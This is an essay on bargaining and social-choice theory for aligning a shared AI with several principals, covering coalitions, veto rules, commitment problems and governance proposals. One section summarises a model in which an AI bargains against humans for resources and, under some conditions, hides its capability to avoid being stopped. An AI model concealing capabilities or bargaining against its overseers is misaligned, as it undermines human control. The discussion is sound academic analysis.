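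A fitted reward can even violate efficiency, scoring one answer above another that every voter prefers. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows this with principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters. A single formula has to fit all the comparisons at once, so it may fit large or common differences at the expense of a small one on which every voter agrees. More flexible formulas, including polynomials of any fixed degree, can still fail in this way. The paper also shows that simple formulas satisfy efficiency when the comparisons are spread evenly in every direction. That condition is idealised, but the result suggests that developers should choose their comparisons more carefully.

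### Bids, points and waiting

Developers could ask people directly how strong their preferences are. Whitfill and Slocum had five people say how much they would pay to replace one answer with a better one, in more than 25,000 cases. Naming an amount took them roughly 6–10% longer than choosing between the answers. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% lower squared error than a model trained on choices alone. The payments were hypothetical, and five people are too few to show how the method would work across a population.

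Rich people can bid more than poor people, which is a serious problem for the utilitarian sum but less so for the Nash solution, which doesn't depend on each party's units. Bids still match utilities only if each extra dollar is worth the same to the bidder. The results also depend on how people are asked. In *New findings from the time trade-off for income approach*, Attema, Krol and colleagues (2017) tried three ways of finding out what people would pay for better health and got considerably different results.

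A designer could instead give everyone 100 points to distribute among the policies. Ana would give about 48 points to medical research, 33 to tutoring and 19 to climate research if she made her points proportional to her utilities. These numbers lead to the same Nash solution as before, but only if she understands that zero points means "no better than the fallback". If she gives zero to whichever policy she likes least, the designer can't tell how that policy compares with the fallback.

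Willingness to wait is another possible measure, since someone who would wait a year for tutoring presumably values it more than someone who would wait a week. But how long people will wait also depends on how patient they are. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, describe the same problem when people are asked how many years of life they would give up in exchange for better health. People who care less about distant years give them up too easily, which biases the results.

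### Can a language model predict the answers?

Interviewing millions of people about every policy would be impractical, so a designer might have a language model predict their utilities. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested "digital twins", language models each given one person's answers to more than 500 questions, by comparing each twin's answers with the real person's across 19 new studies.

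In the table, accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between the two answers, as a fraction of the possible range. The correlation measures how well the model predicts which people will give higher answers than others.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
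| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins were 75% accurate, but a model that knew nothing about the person did almost as well. A bargain depends on how people differ, which the twins captured poorly. Their answers also varied less than people's did. A designer who relied on them would underestimate how much Ana and Ben differ, and would miss some of the conflict that the bargain is meant to settle.

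Later work has the same weakness. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) finds that models predicting personality scores often stay close to the population average, so a low average error doesn't show that they have captured the individual. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), the small model gpt-5.4-nano predicted people's exact answers on a pricing task 57% of the time in one round and 56% in another when it received their full survey. Selecting the relevant evidence for each prediction raised both figures to about 62%. Stronger models may do better. But these tests covered matters such as prices and personality, where people can at least draw on experience, and predicting how someone would value ten years under an unfamiliar AI policy is probably harder.

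Predictions could still reduce the number of interviews. The designer could use them to compute a provisional bargain, find out which prediction errors would change it, and ask people only about the policies those errors would affect. A designer who distrusts all these numbers can instead use a method that needs only rankings, but then can't tell when a small sacrifice by Ana would bring Ben a large gain.

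## Could some principals do better by breaking away?

Two principals who fail to agree are left with the fallback, but when there are three or more, some of them can leave and build an AI together without the rest. The Nash solution keeps each principal above its own fallback, but the formula doesn't account for what a pair could achieve by leaving together.

Treutlein gives an example in which three parties each get 3 without an agreement. Under the Nash solution they get 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67, but the first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. The first two can do a lot for the third party, which can do little for them in return. They would also do better by breaking away under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

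### What a group can make by itself

A coalition is any group of parties, and its value is the most its members can make in total without anyone else. For now, we assume that the parties can pay each other in money, so a coalition's members can divide its value however they like.

A division of the total is in the core if every coalition gets at least its value, so no group can do better by leaving. The Shapley value instead bases each party's share on what it contributes. If the parties join one at a time, each adds some amount to the coalition's value. A party's Shapley value is the average amount it adds over all possible joining orders.

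Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe can each make nothing alone, any pair can make 10, and all three can make 12. Whatever order they join in, the first adds 0, the second adds 10 and the third adds 2. Each person is equally likely to be in each place, so each person's Shapley value is 4. Any pair would then get 8 in total, but could make 10 by leaving.

No other division would keep them together. Every pair must get at least 10, and adding up the three pairs counts each person twice, so twice the total must be at least 30. The total must therefore be at least 15, but the three have only 12, so the core is empty.

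If Ana and Ben leave and take 5 each, Chloe can offer Ben 6 to join her and keep 4. Ana, who now has nothing, can offer Chloe 5, and so on. Real negotiators would eventually stop, but if they stop with a pair, they lose the extra 2 that all three could have made. Lowering what a departing pair can make would help. If it were only 8, the equal division would be stable.

*Cooperative Integer Programming Games* (Lee, Hildebrand and Büyüktahtakın, 2026) explains why pooling resources can lead to an empty core. If output grows in proportion to the pooled resources, the core always contains at least one division, which pays parties for their resources at suitable prices. For example, suppose three people each own one unit of computing power. If two units make 10 and three make 15, a price of 5 per unit gives every pair the 10 it could make on its own. The core can be empty when projects are indivisible.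 A training run might need two whole units, leaving a third that adds only 2.

### When one party owns the scarce resource

Now suppose Chloe owns the only large supply of computing power. She can make 10 with either Ana or Ben, and all three together can make 12. Chloe alone makes nothing, and so does any group without her.

| Order of joining | Ana adds | Ben adds | Chloe adds |
|---|---|---|---|
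| Ana, Ben, Chloe | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Ana, Chloe, Ben | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Ben, Ana, Chloe | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Ben, Chloe, Ana | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Chloe, Ana, Ben | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Chloe, Ben, Ana | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2⅓ | 2⅓ | 7⅓ |

In any division in the core, Ben and Chloe together get at least the 10 they could make without Ana, which leaves her at most 2. Ben also gets at most 2, for the same reason, so Chloe gets at least 8. The core even includes the division that gives Chloe all 12.

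The Shapley value is therefore unstable here too. It gives Ana and Chloe 9⅔ between them, so they could gain ⅓ by leaving Ben, who would lose 2⅓. The Nash solution, with a fallback of 0 for everyone, gives each person 4, so Ana and Chloe could gain 2 by leaving.

Chloe does so well in the core because Ana and Ben compete for her computing power. Her position changes abruptly if others own some too. In the table below, each owner can work with one engineer, Ana or Ben, and each pair makes 10.

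| Owners of computing power | Each owner's payoff in the core | Each owner's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.67 |
| 2 | Anything from 0 to 10, the same for both | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.33 |

With three owners, Ana and Ben are the scarce parties and get everything. The Shapley value responds more gradually, so it looks fairer, but it still gives Chloe a share for her chips whether she built them or stole them. Under either rule, a party that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing, so the hens in the earlier example would get no help.

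Dividing the gains by contribution is sometimes stable. If no party's contribution shrinks as the coalition it joins grows, the game is called convex, and the Shapley value is in the core. The first example would be convex if a pair could make only 3, because successive members would then add 0, 3 and 9. A joint AI project may not be convex, since a third member adds little once two have enough chips for a training run. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) likewise finds that the result for convex games doesn't apply to its teams of AI agents, whose skills can overlap.

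### What the others do after a group leaves

Using coalition values means assuming that a group's success doesn't depend on what outsiders do. Lee and colleagues make this assumption explicitly, but it is doubtful for states with rival AI projects. Suppose that if Ana and Ben left Chloe out, she would start a race that lowered their value by 2. If the same were true whoever was excluded, every pair's value in the first example would fall to 8. The equal division would then be stable, but only because any pair that left would face a race.

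Treutlein shows that whether a stable agreement exists can depend on this assumption. He considers cases where each party's utility is the sum of what every party does for it. Some agreement is always stable if a coalition thinking of leaving expects outsiders to do the worst they can without breaking his rule against acting merely to do harm. If the coalition instead expects each outsider to pursue its own aims separately, there may be no stable agreement. He also notes that the Nash solution is in the core whenever its fallback is, so a designer who can find a stable fallback can reach a stable agreement by bargaining from it.

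### One policy for everybody

So far we have assumed that the parties can divide their gains like money. But everyone lives under the same policy when they share an AI, and Ana can't give Ben part of her satisfaction with it. A second version of the core divides probability instead. The AI may choose its plan by lottery, and a group containing a third of the parties can claim a third of the probability.

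More exactly, a lottery p is in this core if there is no group S and no other lottery q such that

(|S| / n) × uᵢ(q) ≥ uᵢ(p)

for every member i of S, with a strict inequality for at least one. Here |S| is the number of members, n is the number of parties, and uᵢ is party i's expected utility. The group may pick any lottery, but gets it only with a probability equal to its share, and the remaining probability counts as worth 0.

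Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each have a favourite plan worth 1 to that person and 0 to the other two. A joint plan is worth 0.9 each to Ana and Ben and 0 to Chloe.

| Rule | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Who could do better with their share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | Chloe, who could get 0.33 |
| Random dictatorship | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Ana and Ben, who could get 0.60 each |
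| Nash solution, fallback 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.33 | Nobody |

The Nash solution runs the joint plan with probability two-thirds and Chloe's favourite with probability one-third. Ray Chaudhury, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability*, give a short proof that maximising the product of utilities always leads to this kind of stability when the utilities are concave, as they are for lotteries:

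1. Start from the lottery with the largest product and shift a tiny amount of probability to any other lottery. The product can't rise. It follows that if we divide each party's utility under the other lottery by its utility under the first, these ratios add up to at most n.
2. Suppose a group S could do better with its share. Each member's ratio would have to be at least n/|S|, and at least one would have to be higher.
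3. The ratios of the |S| members alone would then add up to more than n, which contradicts the first step.

The result guarantees each party at least 1/n of the most it could have when S is a single party, and it guarantees efficiency when S is everybody. The 1/n guarantee depends on where we set the zero on each party's scale, because the proof treats the probability a group doesn't control as worth 0 to its members. Efficiency doesn't depend on the zero, because all the parties together control all the probability.

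Ray Chaudhury and colleagues applied the idea to federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without handing over their data. In a test with three participants and a neural network that classifies images, the standard averaging method gave them utilities of 0.25, 3.25 and 3.46. Maximising the product of their utilities gave 1.63, 3.17 and 3.32, so the worst-served participant gained far more than the others lost. But for neural networks, the proof only rules out better alternatives among models close to the trained one.

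Some people might object to the compromise itself. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, argue that each party's share of the probability should go entirely to its favourite option. They imagine one child who always gets the second-best seat in a car while another alternates between the best and the worst. The first child may be just as satisfied overall but never gets the best seat. In the example above, their rule leads to random dictatorship. They accept such losses in order to give each party an equal voice, but it is hard to see why Ana and Ben should have to accept them when both would rather combine their shares.

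### Writing a consensus statement

In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) build this version of the core into a language model that writes a statement for a group of people who disagree. They represent each person by a language model, such as one prompted with that person's written opinion. A person's utility for a statement is the probability that their model would write it.

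A statement is a path through a tree, in which each branch adds a token (a word or part of a word). The method lists the complete paths, finds the lottery over them with the largest product of expected utilities, and works backwards to the probability of each next token. Choosing each token with these probabilities reproduces the lottery exactly, so the result is in the core.

Blair and Larson checked this on a small artificial tree with three choices at each of four steps, giving 81 possible statements. For every possible group, they calculated the largest factor by which all its members could multiply their utilities, given the group's share of the probability. A factor above 1 means the group can block the policy. For the Nash policy, the factor stayed at 1 however polarised the simulated people were. As polarisation rose, the utilitarian policy, which always writes the same statement,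 became highly vulnerable to blocking, and a policy that picked statements at random also became easier to block.

The test confirms that the calculation works, but it doesn't show that real people would accept the statements. The probability that a model writes a sentence is a questionable measure of how much someone values it. When Blair and Larson compared a similar score with 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion, the correlation was fairly low, though it improved when the model's input included more of each person's opinion.

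Listing every path is also impossible for long texts. The designer can group tokens into larger blocks, but the guarantee then covers only the statements that remain. Blair and Larson prove that the best product among these can be arbitrarily far below the best among all statements.

The guarantee also applies only to the lottery, not to the statement drawn from it. To choose a single statement, Blair and Larson instead search for the one that does best for the least satisfied person. On three real disagreements, their search did better by this standard than several alternatives, including versions of the Habermas Machine, an earlier system that drafts group statements and puts them to a vote. They recommend using the statements to inform discussion, not as binding decisions. An AI's target would be binding, so a group that loses the draw may want to leave even if it thought the lottery was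 fair.

### A right to veto

The proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981, can protect minorities without measuring anyone's utility. It lets any group veto a share of the options equal to its share of the parties. A group with 60% of the parties can block an option if its members all prefer the same 40% of the options to it. For a group with 30% of the parties, the members must all prefer the same 70% of the options.

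An AI has infinitely many possible policies, so *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) measures the size of a set of policies by volume rather than by counting. The paper describes each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. These descriptions form a geometric shape, and a set's size is the fraction of the shape's volume that it fills.

To find a policy that no group can block, the parties take turns removing the policies they like least. In the calculation, each of the n parties removes slightly less than 1/n of the original volume of policies, so some always remains. The AI then follows the remaining policy with the highest total utility, which makes the result efficient. Doubling Ben's numbers doesn't change which policies he would remove.

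Suppose an AI chooses at each moment between Ana's project and Ben's. Each person can veto half the volume of possible policies, so the AI has to spend half its time on each project. But if the designer lists Ana's project as two actions that do the same thing, more of the volume consists of policies that favour her, and Ben's project gets only 29% of the time. Whoever describes the AI's options can therefore shift the result, much as adding bad options can shift a worst-point fallback.

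Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) face the same difficulty in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, where the options are statements written by a language model. They weight statements by how often the model produces them, so if 1% of its statements insult a minority, that minority can veto them even if it is small. But they acknowledge that the parties must already find the model's range of statements broadly acceptable. In their tests on simulated preferences, ordinary voting rules sometimes picked statements that sizeable groups would have blocked.

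Alamdari and colleagues left the veto core out of their experiment but tested a related rule, which looks for a policy that every party ranks as high as possible among all policies. They prove that there is always a policy that each party prefers to at least 37% of the alternatives. In a simulation, five parties each cared about a different warehouse, and the AI could inspect only one at a time. The rule produced nearly equal results for the parties, with a Gini index (0 means perfect equality) of 0.02, compared with 0.44 for the utilitarian sum. The parties' rewards were on different scales, which put the sum at a disadvantage.

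### Unequal power

Both kinds of guarantee can allow for unequal weights. In the probability version, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues replace a group's share of the parties with its share of the total weight, and raise each party's utility to the power of its weight before multiplying. If Chloe has half the weight and Ana and Ben have a quarter each, the joint plan and Chloe's favourite each get a 50% chance, which is worth 0.45 each to Ana and Ben and 0.5 to Chloe. The unweighted product would give Chloe only 0.33, less than the 0.5 she could get by putting her half of the probability on her favourite.

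*k-Approval Veto* (2025) describes Kizilkaya and Kempe's version of vetoes, in which both voters and options can have unequal weights. For example, a designer can give more weight to options that more voters rank among their top k choices. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) describes the choice of k as a trade-off between majority power and minority protection.

All these guarantees assume that a group's power is the sum of its members' power. Majority voting breaks this assumption, because two parties out of three control everything. In the earlier example with the joint plan, no policy would then be stable:

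- To satisfy Ana and Ben, the AI must never run Chloe's favourite, since they would both gain by replacing it with the joint plan.
- To satisfy Ana and Chloe, it may run only their two favourites, since a suitable mix of these is better for both than any other plan.
- Only Ana's favourite meets both conditions, but Ben and Chloe would both prefer a coin toss between their own.

If all three had to consent to any change, no pair could overturn the agreement, but how much each could demand would again depend on the fallback.

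An equal share of probability may also be worth less to a party than leaving. If Chloe could build a machine worth 0.5 to her, the AI would have to run her favourite at least half the time to keep her. If Ana and Ben benefited equally, each would then get at most 0.45, less than the 0.60 they are each entitled to when they hold two-thirds of the probability between them. So no policy can both keep Chloe in the project and give all three parties equal influence.

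## Will the bargain hold when power shifts?

A party can leave an agreement once they have a better alternative. If the AI stays off when Ana and Ben fail to agree, the Nash solution gives Ana two-thirds of the capacity and Ben a utility of 0.577. If Ben later acquires a machine that gives him a utility of 0.6, he does better by leaving. Ana may foresee this and act before he gets the machine.

### A promise the stronger side won't keep

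Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states would fight when some agreement would leave both better off. Two of his answers are that states hide how strong and determined they are, and that a state may be unable to commit to the agreement.

Suppose the shared AI will run for ten years, and each year's capacity is worth 1, however Ana and Ben divide it. Today Ana could try to seize the AI permanently, with an 80% chance of success, but the fight would destroy a tenth of its value. Her expected value from fighting would be 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.2, and Ben's would be 1.8. Both would prefer an agreement that gives her 7.5 and him 2.5.

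But from next year, Ben will have the 80% chance of winning. He could then expect 0.72 a year for the remaining nine years by fighting, so he won't settle for less. That leaves Ana at most 0.28 a year. Even if he gives her all of the first year's capacity, her total is at most 1 + 9 × 0.28 = 3.52. She therefore tries to seize the AI now, although both would do better if Ben could bind himself to the agreement.

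*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes the same mechanism. The temporarily weak side has to promise the strong side at least as much as the strong side could lock in by acting today. If the shift in power is large and fast enough, the weak side will want to break that promise later, and both sides know it. With a smaller shift, the promise can be credible. If Ben's chance of winning rose only from 20% to 34% and stayed there, he could credibly offer Ana just over 7.2, and she would have no reason to attack.

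Powell finds this mechanism in preventive wars, in first strikes, and in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis. A share of an AI's capacity could also affect future bargaining power. If Ben can use his third to design a better machine, every hour he gets strengthens him in the next round of talks. Ana then has a reason to refuse a split she would accept if he could use his share only for his own projects.

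In these models, the rising party wants peace because its position will improve if it waits. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that Germany and Japan were weak and rising, yet went to war in the Second World War. So a project's founders can't assume that only the members in decline will break the agreement.

### Betting on different forecasts

The balance between the parties can also change because they disagreed about the future when they signed. Critch proves that if two principals hold different beliefs, an efficient AI must change the weights on their utilities as it learns. It multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal had assigned to what the AI observes.

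Suppose Ana thinks a new kind of chip has an 80% chance of working, and Ben thinks the chance is 20%. The AI starts by giving Ana and Ben equal weight, and it divides its capacity between them after it sees whether the chip works.

| | Ana's weight | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip works | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| The chip fails | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| What each expects beforehand | – | 0.79 | 0.83 |
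| Weights fixed at one half | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Ana and Ben each expect to do better than under fixed weights, so both are willing to sign. But if the chip works, Ben gets less than 2% of the capacity and would leave for any machine worth more than 0.13 to him.

Critch assumes that the principals know the policy and each other's beliefs, and still disagree. Ben therefore can't complain that anyone misled him, but he may still regret the agreement. The designer can reduce the danger by making the implied bet smaller. If Ben will have a machine worth 0.4, the AI could give Ana 84% of the capacity if the chip works and 39% if it fails. Ana then expects 0.75 and Ben about 0.70, each by their own beliefs. Both give up some of the bet's expected gains, but if he loses the bet, Ben no longer gains by leaving.

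### When the AI is the other party

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) treats the AI as a party with its own goal. He asks whether mutual dependence between humans and AI would keep humans better off than they were before AI.

In his model, humans get a share x of all resources and the AI gets the rest. The human payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is the productivity of the resources humans hold. Before AI, humans have all the resources and s is 1, so their payoff is 0.63. If AI raises s to 4, they get the same payoff from a quarter of the resources.

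Without human help, the AI produces only a fraction θ of its full output. An AI that doesn't care about humans will give up at most the share it would lose without them, 1 − θ. With s at 4, humans can therefore beat their old payoff only if this share is more than a quarter. This assumes that a quarter is also enough to keep human workers and institutions going. The AI's capability doesn't affect this condition, because it raises the AI's output with and without humans in the same proportion.

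Humans also have leverage if they can damage the AI when talks fail. Mohseni measures the damage as a fraction of what the AI could produce, so the same amount of damage counts for less as the AI becomes more capable.

Even an AI that needs humans may leave them worse off than before. Suppose humans would get only 70% of their old payoff if talks failed. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power can then limit them to about that much, unless it has to give them more to keep them working.

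If the AI needs nothing from humans and they can't damage it, they do better than before only if it cares about them. Mohseni gives the AI a utility that puts weight α on the human payoff and 1 − α on its own goal. Whichever bargaining solution the parties use, α must be at least

κh / (κh + b).

Here κ is the AI's output per unit of resources, b is the old human payoff, and h is the share that restores it. With h at 0.25 and b at 0.63, the minimum is about 0.80 when κ is 10 and about 0.98 when κ is 100. These figures depend on the units of the two payoffs. The minimum approaches 1 only if the AI's use for extra resources keeps growing relative to what humans need, which Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals.

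He also studies what happens if humans can stop an AI from becoming independent. They will stop it if they expect the later agreement to be worse for them than the present one, even when some later division would be better for both sides. A binding promise from the AI would solve the problem. In one of his computed examples, making the AI moderately caring led humans to stop it more often, because they had a better present agreement to lose.

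These are theorems about a model, and they depend on Mohseni's assumption that as AI becomes more capable, it needs humans less, gains bargaining power and suffers less from conflict, while humans suffer more from it. But new work for humans might keep appearing, so the AI might not stop depending on them. And if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have, people would lose nothing if talks failed.

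Mohseni notes that if the AI is only a tool, the other party is the people who control it, and α is how much they care about everyone else. The result about dependence also applies well here. Suppose a joint project would lose 30% of its output without the members that make equipment for chip factories. A self-interested leading member would give up at most 30% of the output to keep them, and at most 15% once it could replace half of what they supply. The equipment makers may get less, because Mohseni also proves that interchangeable suppliers who compete with each other get only their fallbacks.

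The claim that the stronger side must care almost perfectly is harder to apply to governments. Much of what they want, such as security and prosperity for a fixed territory, doesn't require unlimited resources. Governments also seem more likely than Mohseni's most capable AI to need something from one another.

His result on competition among AIs may also apply to states and companies. Suppose AIs spread faster when they keep more resources, and those that care about humans leave them 20% while the others leave nothing. The uncaring AIs take over unless they expect to lose at least 20% of their resources in penalties. If monitors catch half of them, the penalty has to be at least 40% of their resources. States and companies that honour a costly bargain face similar pressure from rivals that break it and invest what they save.

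### The date of the bargain

In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the Nash solution can give very different results depending on when people bargain. Some people have a few needs that they value highly but can satisfy with few resources, and beyond these they value every extra unit equally. If they bargain while they are poor, they may get most of what they want from a small share. Once they are rich, only a large amount will satisfy them.

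Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing 100 units of a resource. Ana values every unit equally. Ben needs the first unit to live on and values it 1,000 times as much as any later one. If they bargain while neither has anything, the Nash solution gives Ben one unit and Ana 99. Ben gets 91% of the utility he would have with all 100 units.

If they wait until Ben has his first unit, he gains only from the units beyond it. The Nash solution then divides the other 99 evenly, and he ends up with 50.5. So Ana wants to sign now, while Ben wants to wait if he can survive until then. They therefore also have to bargain over the date, and the party least able to wait will probably have to accept an early one.

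### Four ways to write the agreement

Suppose again that Ben acquires a machine worth 0.6 to him. The shared AI can't run without his part of the hardware, so Ana gets 0 if he leaves.

| What the agreement provides | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| A split fixed for good, which nobody enforces | 0 | 0.60 |
| A split fixed for good, which the AI enforces | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| A formula that tops up any party who would gain by leaving | 0.64 | 0.60 |
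| New talks, with Ben's machine running in the meantime | 0.34 | 0.81 |

If no one can enforce the deal, Ana does better by topping up Ben's share than by insisting on the old split. The formula leaves her with more than new talks would, because it treats his machine as an exit option rather than as his fallback. But someone has to measure what the machine is worth to Ben, and he has a reason to exaggerate.

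Scheduled renegotiation gives the parties a chance to correct mistakes that no formula accounted for. It also gives each party a reason to improve its fallback before every round, so renegotiating every five years could renew the arms race each time.

A formula can use something easier to observe than utility. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives an example. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. Votes were based on each member's use of the system, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic. The American share came to 60.1%, partly because long-distance domestic calls also counted, including those to Hawaii and Guam. Other rules guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%, so its control didn't depend on the formula alone.

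The agreement was temporary. All the parties expected the American lead in technology to shrink, and the Europeans accepted unfavourable terms in return for a promise of new talks. The talks began in 1969, and the final terms, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and ended the management role of COMSAT, the American company that had been running the system.

The United States was the declining party here, yet it agreed to the talks and accepted a smaller share because it cared most about moving quickly and controlling the early decisions, especially the choice of satellite. Its allies gave it that speed and early control in return and couldn't take them back later, which avoids the problem Powell describes. Losing influence over satellites was also much less dangerous than losing influence over advanced AI might be.

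### Shares for an AGI project

Forethought's 2026 proposal for an international AGI project copies much of this design. It fixes the shares in advance. The United States gets 52%, the other founders together get 15%, and 23% is for sale to later members. The remaining 10% is for countries that agree not to train frontier models on their own, with half divided equally among them and half by population. These terms are also temporary, and the members must replace them within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

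The timing may be worse for the other founders than it was in Intelsat. If AGI increases the American lead, the new talks will take place when the others have least to offer. The United States could also block any change to its share, because an amendment needs two-thirds of the votes and everyone else together holds only 48%. The draft sets a deadline for new terms but doesn't say what happens if the members miss it. If the old terms continue, the United States has little reason to concede anything.

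The proposal tries to protect the other founders by making it hard for the United States to take over. Half of the computing power would be outside American territory, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model and divide it among the founders, if this is technically feasible, so that two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock it. But a founder with access to a kill switch could also threaten to use it in ordinary disputes, and these controls would offer little protection once a member could rebuild the system by itself. The Intelsat report leaves open whether anything could hold a member to its commitments after it had gained a decisive advantage.

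New talks could instead begin when AI reaches an agreed level of capability. *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention* (MacAskill, 2026) proposes a threshold that would trigger a global convention on how to govern very rapid AI progress. Such a trigger could bring the parties together before one of them has pulled far ahead. But the trigger could fail if capability is hidden. In Mohseni's model, every highly capable AI hides its capability, whatever its goals, if hiding is easy enough and humans would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable. A country with a secret lead would have a similar reason to hide it if disclosure meant renegotiating its share.

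### Letting the AI enforce the deal

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that superintelligent AI could make iron-clad contracts possible, which would solve the problem in the ten-year example. If the AI could hold Ben to the agreement, Ana would get 7.5 instead of the 7.2 she could expect from fighting. Ben would get 2.5 instead of 1.8 because he could no longer break his promise.

The AI would need a lot of power to do this. It would have to notice if Ben was building a machine or preparing to seize the hardware, and stop him. It would also have to resist Ana if she tried to change its instructions. Mohseni adds that an enforcement device may have to bind a party that later becomes able to outwit it. He recommends building such devices while humans can still halt the AI's development, because the terms of any later device would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. The same advice applies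 to the weaker members of a joint project.

### Binding people who never signed

An agreement that nobody can reopen also binds people who weren't born when the parties signed it. If the designer misjudged Ben's fallback, or left out beings who turn out to be able to suffer, the AI will repeat the mistake for as long as it runs. Forethought proposes to avoid locking in major decisions where possible. But if every term can be reopened, a party that becomes strong enough can remove the protections that persuaded the others to join.

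It seems better for the founders to make minimum shares and the ban on seizing the AI very hard to change, but let later members revise how the rest is divided. The founders should also decide in advance what applies if later members can't agree on a revision.

Since the protections may contain mistakes too, the founders could allow changes that take effect only after a long delay, such as thirty years. A party that is strong today would be less tempted to rewrite the rules in its favour, because it might be weak by the time the changes applied. But this works only while the parties are unsure who will be strong in thirty years. If AGI gives one of them a lasting lead, that party can safely vote for rules that favour the strong.

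## Does agreement make the target right, or only keep the peace?

An agreement that survives every shift in power keeps the peace, but its terms may still be unjust. Philosophers who base morality on agreement disagree about this. Contractarians, in the tradition of Thomas Hobbes, think a rule has authority over people because following it benefits each of them, given their current positions. Contractualists, such as John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, think people must be able to accept the terms as equals.

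The two views give different answers when the parties' positions depend on what happened between them earlier. Suppose Ana took a machine from Ben by force last year. The machine has a quarter of the shared AI's capacity, so it is worth 0.25 to her and was worth 0.5 to him. They now have to divide the shared AI's capacity.

### Starting from where people stand

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that without a government everyone has reason to fear everyone else. People therefore do better if they all give up their freedom to attack one another and obey a sovereign who enforces the peace. He also thought that where there is no government, even a promise made out of fear is binding.

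The economist James Buchanan gave a modern version in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). Without law, people settle into a balance of production, theft and defence. They can all gain from a pact to disarm, because they can stop putting effort into stealing and guarding. The pact starts from whatever that balance gives each of them, and Buchanan accepted that very unequal strength could lead to something like slavery. On this view, Ana's fallback includes the stolen machine and Ben's is 0. If they then use the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, she gets 71% of the capacity.

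David Gauthier, whose *Morals by Agreement* left animals outside the contract, proposed both a bargaining rule and a limit on the fallback. Under his rule, each party first claims the most it could have without pushing anyone else below their fallback. Ana's relative concession is the part of her possible gain that she gives up:

(U − u) / (U − u₀).

Gauthier's principle of minimax relative concession picks the policy that makes the largest concession as small as possible. A person's concession is the share of her claimed gain over her fallback that she gives up. With both fallbacks at 0, the Nash split has Ana concede 33% of her claim and Ben 42%. Gauthier's principle instead picks x = 0.618, where each concedes 38%, because any other split makes one of them concede more.

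That is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, since conceding 38% of a possible gain means keeping 62% of it. The two rules can differ when there are more parties. In the earlier example with Chloe, the AI stays idle under Kalai–Smorodinsky, but under Gauthier's rule it tosses a coin between the two projects, so the largest concession is 50%.

Gauthier argued that rational bargainers would agree to make the largest relative concession as small as possible, because nobody can expect another party to make a larger relative concession than they would make themselves. Rubinstein's model of alternating offers leads to the Nash solution instead, so Gauthier's claim is doubtful. An arbitrator could still choose his rule for its fairness.

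His limit on the fallback adapts John Locke's idea that nobody may improve their own position by worsening someone else's. Under this limit, the fallback is what Ana and Ben would have if she had never taken the machine, which is 0 for her and 0.5 for him. This lowers her share from 71% to 41%.

Gauthier defended the limit with a story about masters who spend heavily on forcing their slaves to work. One master suggests freeing the slaves on condition that they continue to serve voluntarily, which would leave both sides better off. But once the coercion ends, the former slaves have no reason to serve. Gauthier concluded that an agreement whose terms reflect past coercion needs more coercion to last.

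A shared AI weakens this argument. If the AI can enforce the split, Ana doesn't need Ben's willing cooperation and has less reason to hand back what she took. The limit is also hard to apply to states, because someone would have to work out what each state would own today if centuries of conquest had never happened.

### Accepting terms as equals

Rawls asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", where they would not know their social status, race, gender, assets, abilities or psychological dispositions (*Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*). Someone behind the veil, who might turn out to be Ben, would have no reason to insist on terms that reward Ana's theft.

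Rawls thought people in this position would choose equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and would allow other inequalities only if these were "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged" (quoted in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*). He meant these principles for the basic institutions of a society and compared people's resources, not their satisfaction. The nearest equivalent for Ana and Ben is an even split, unless an uneven one would give even the person with the smaller share more than they would get from an even split.

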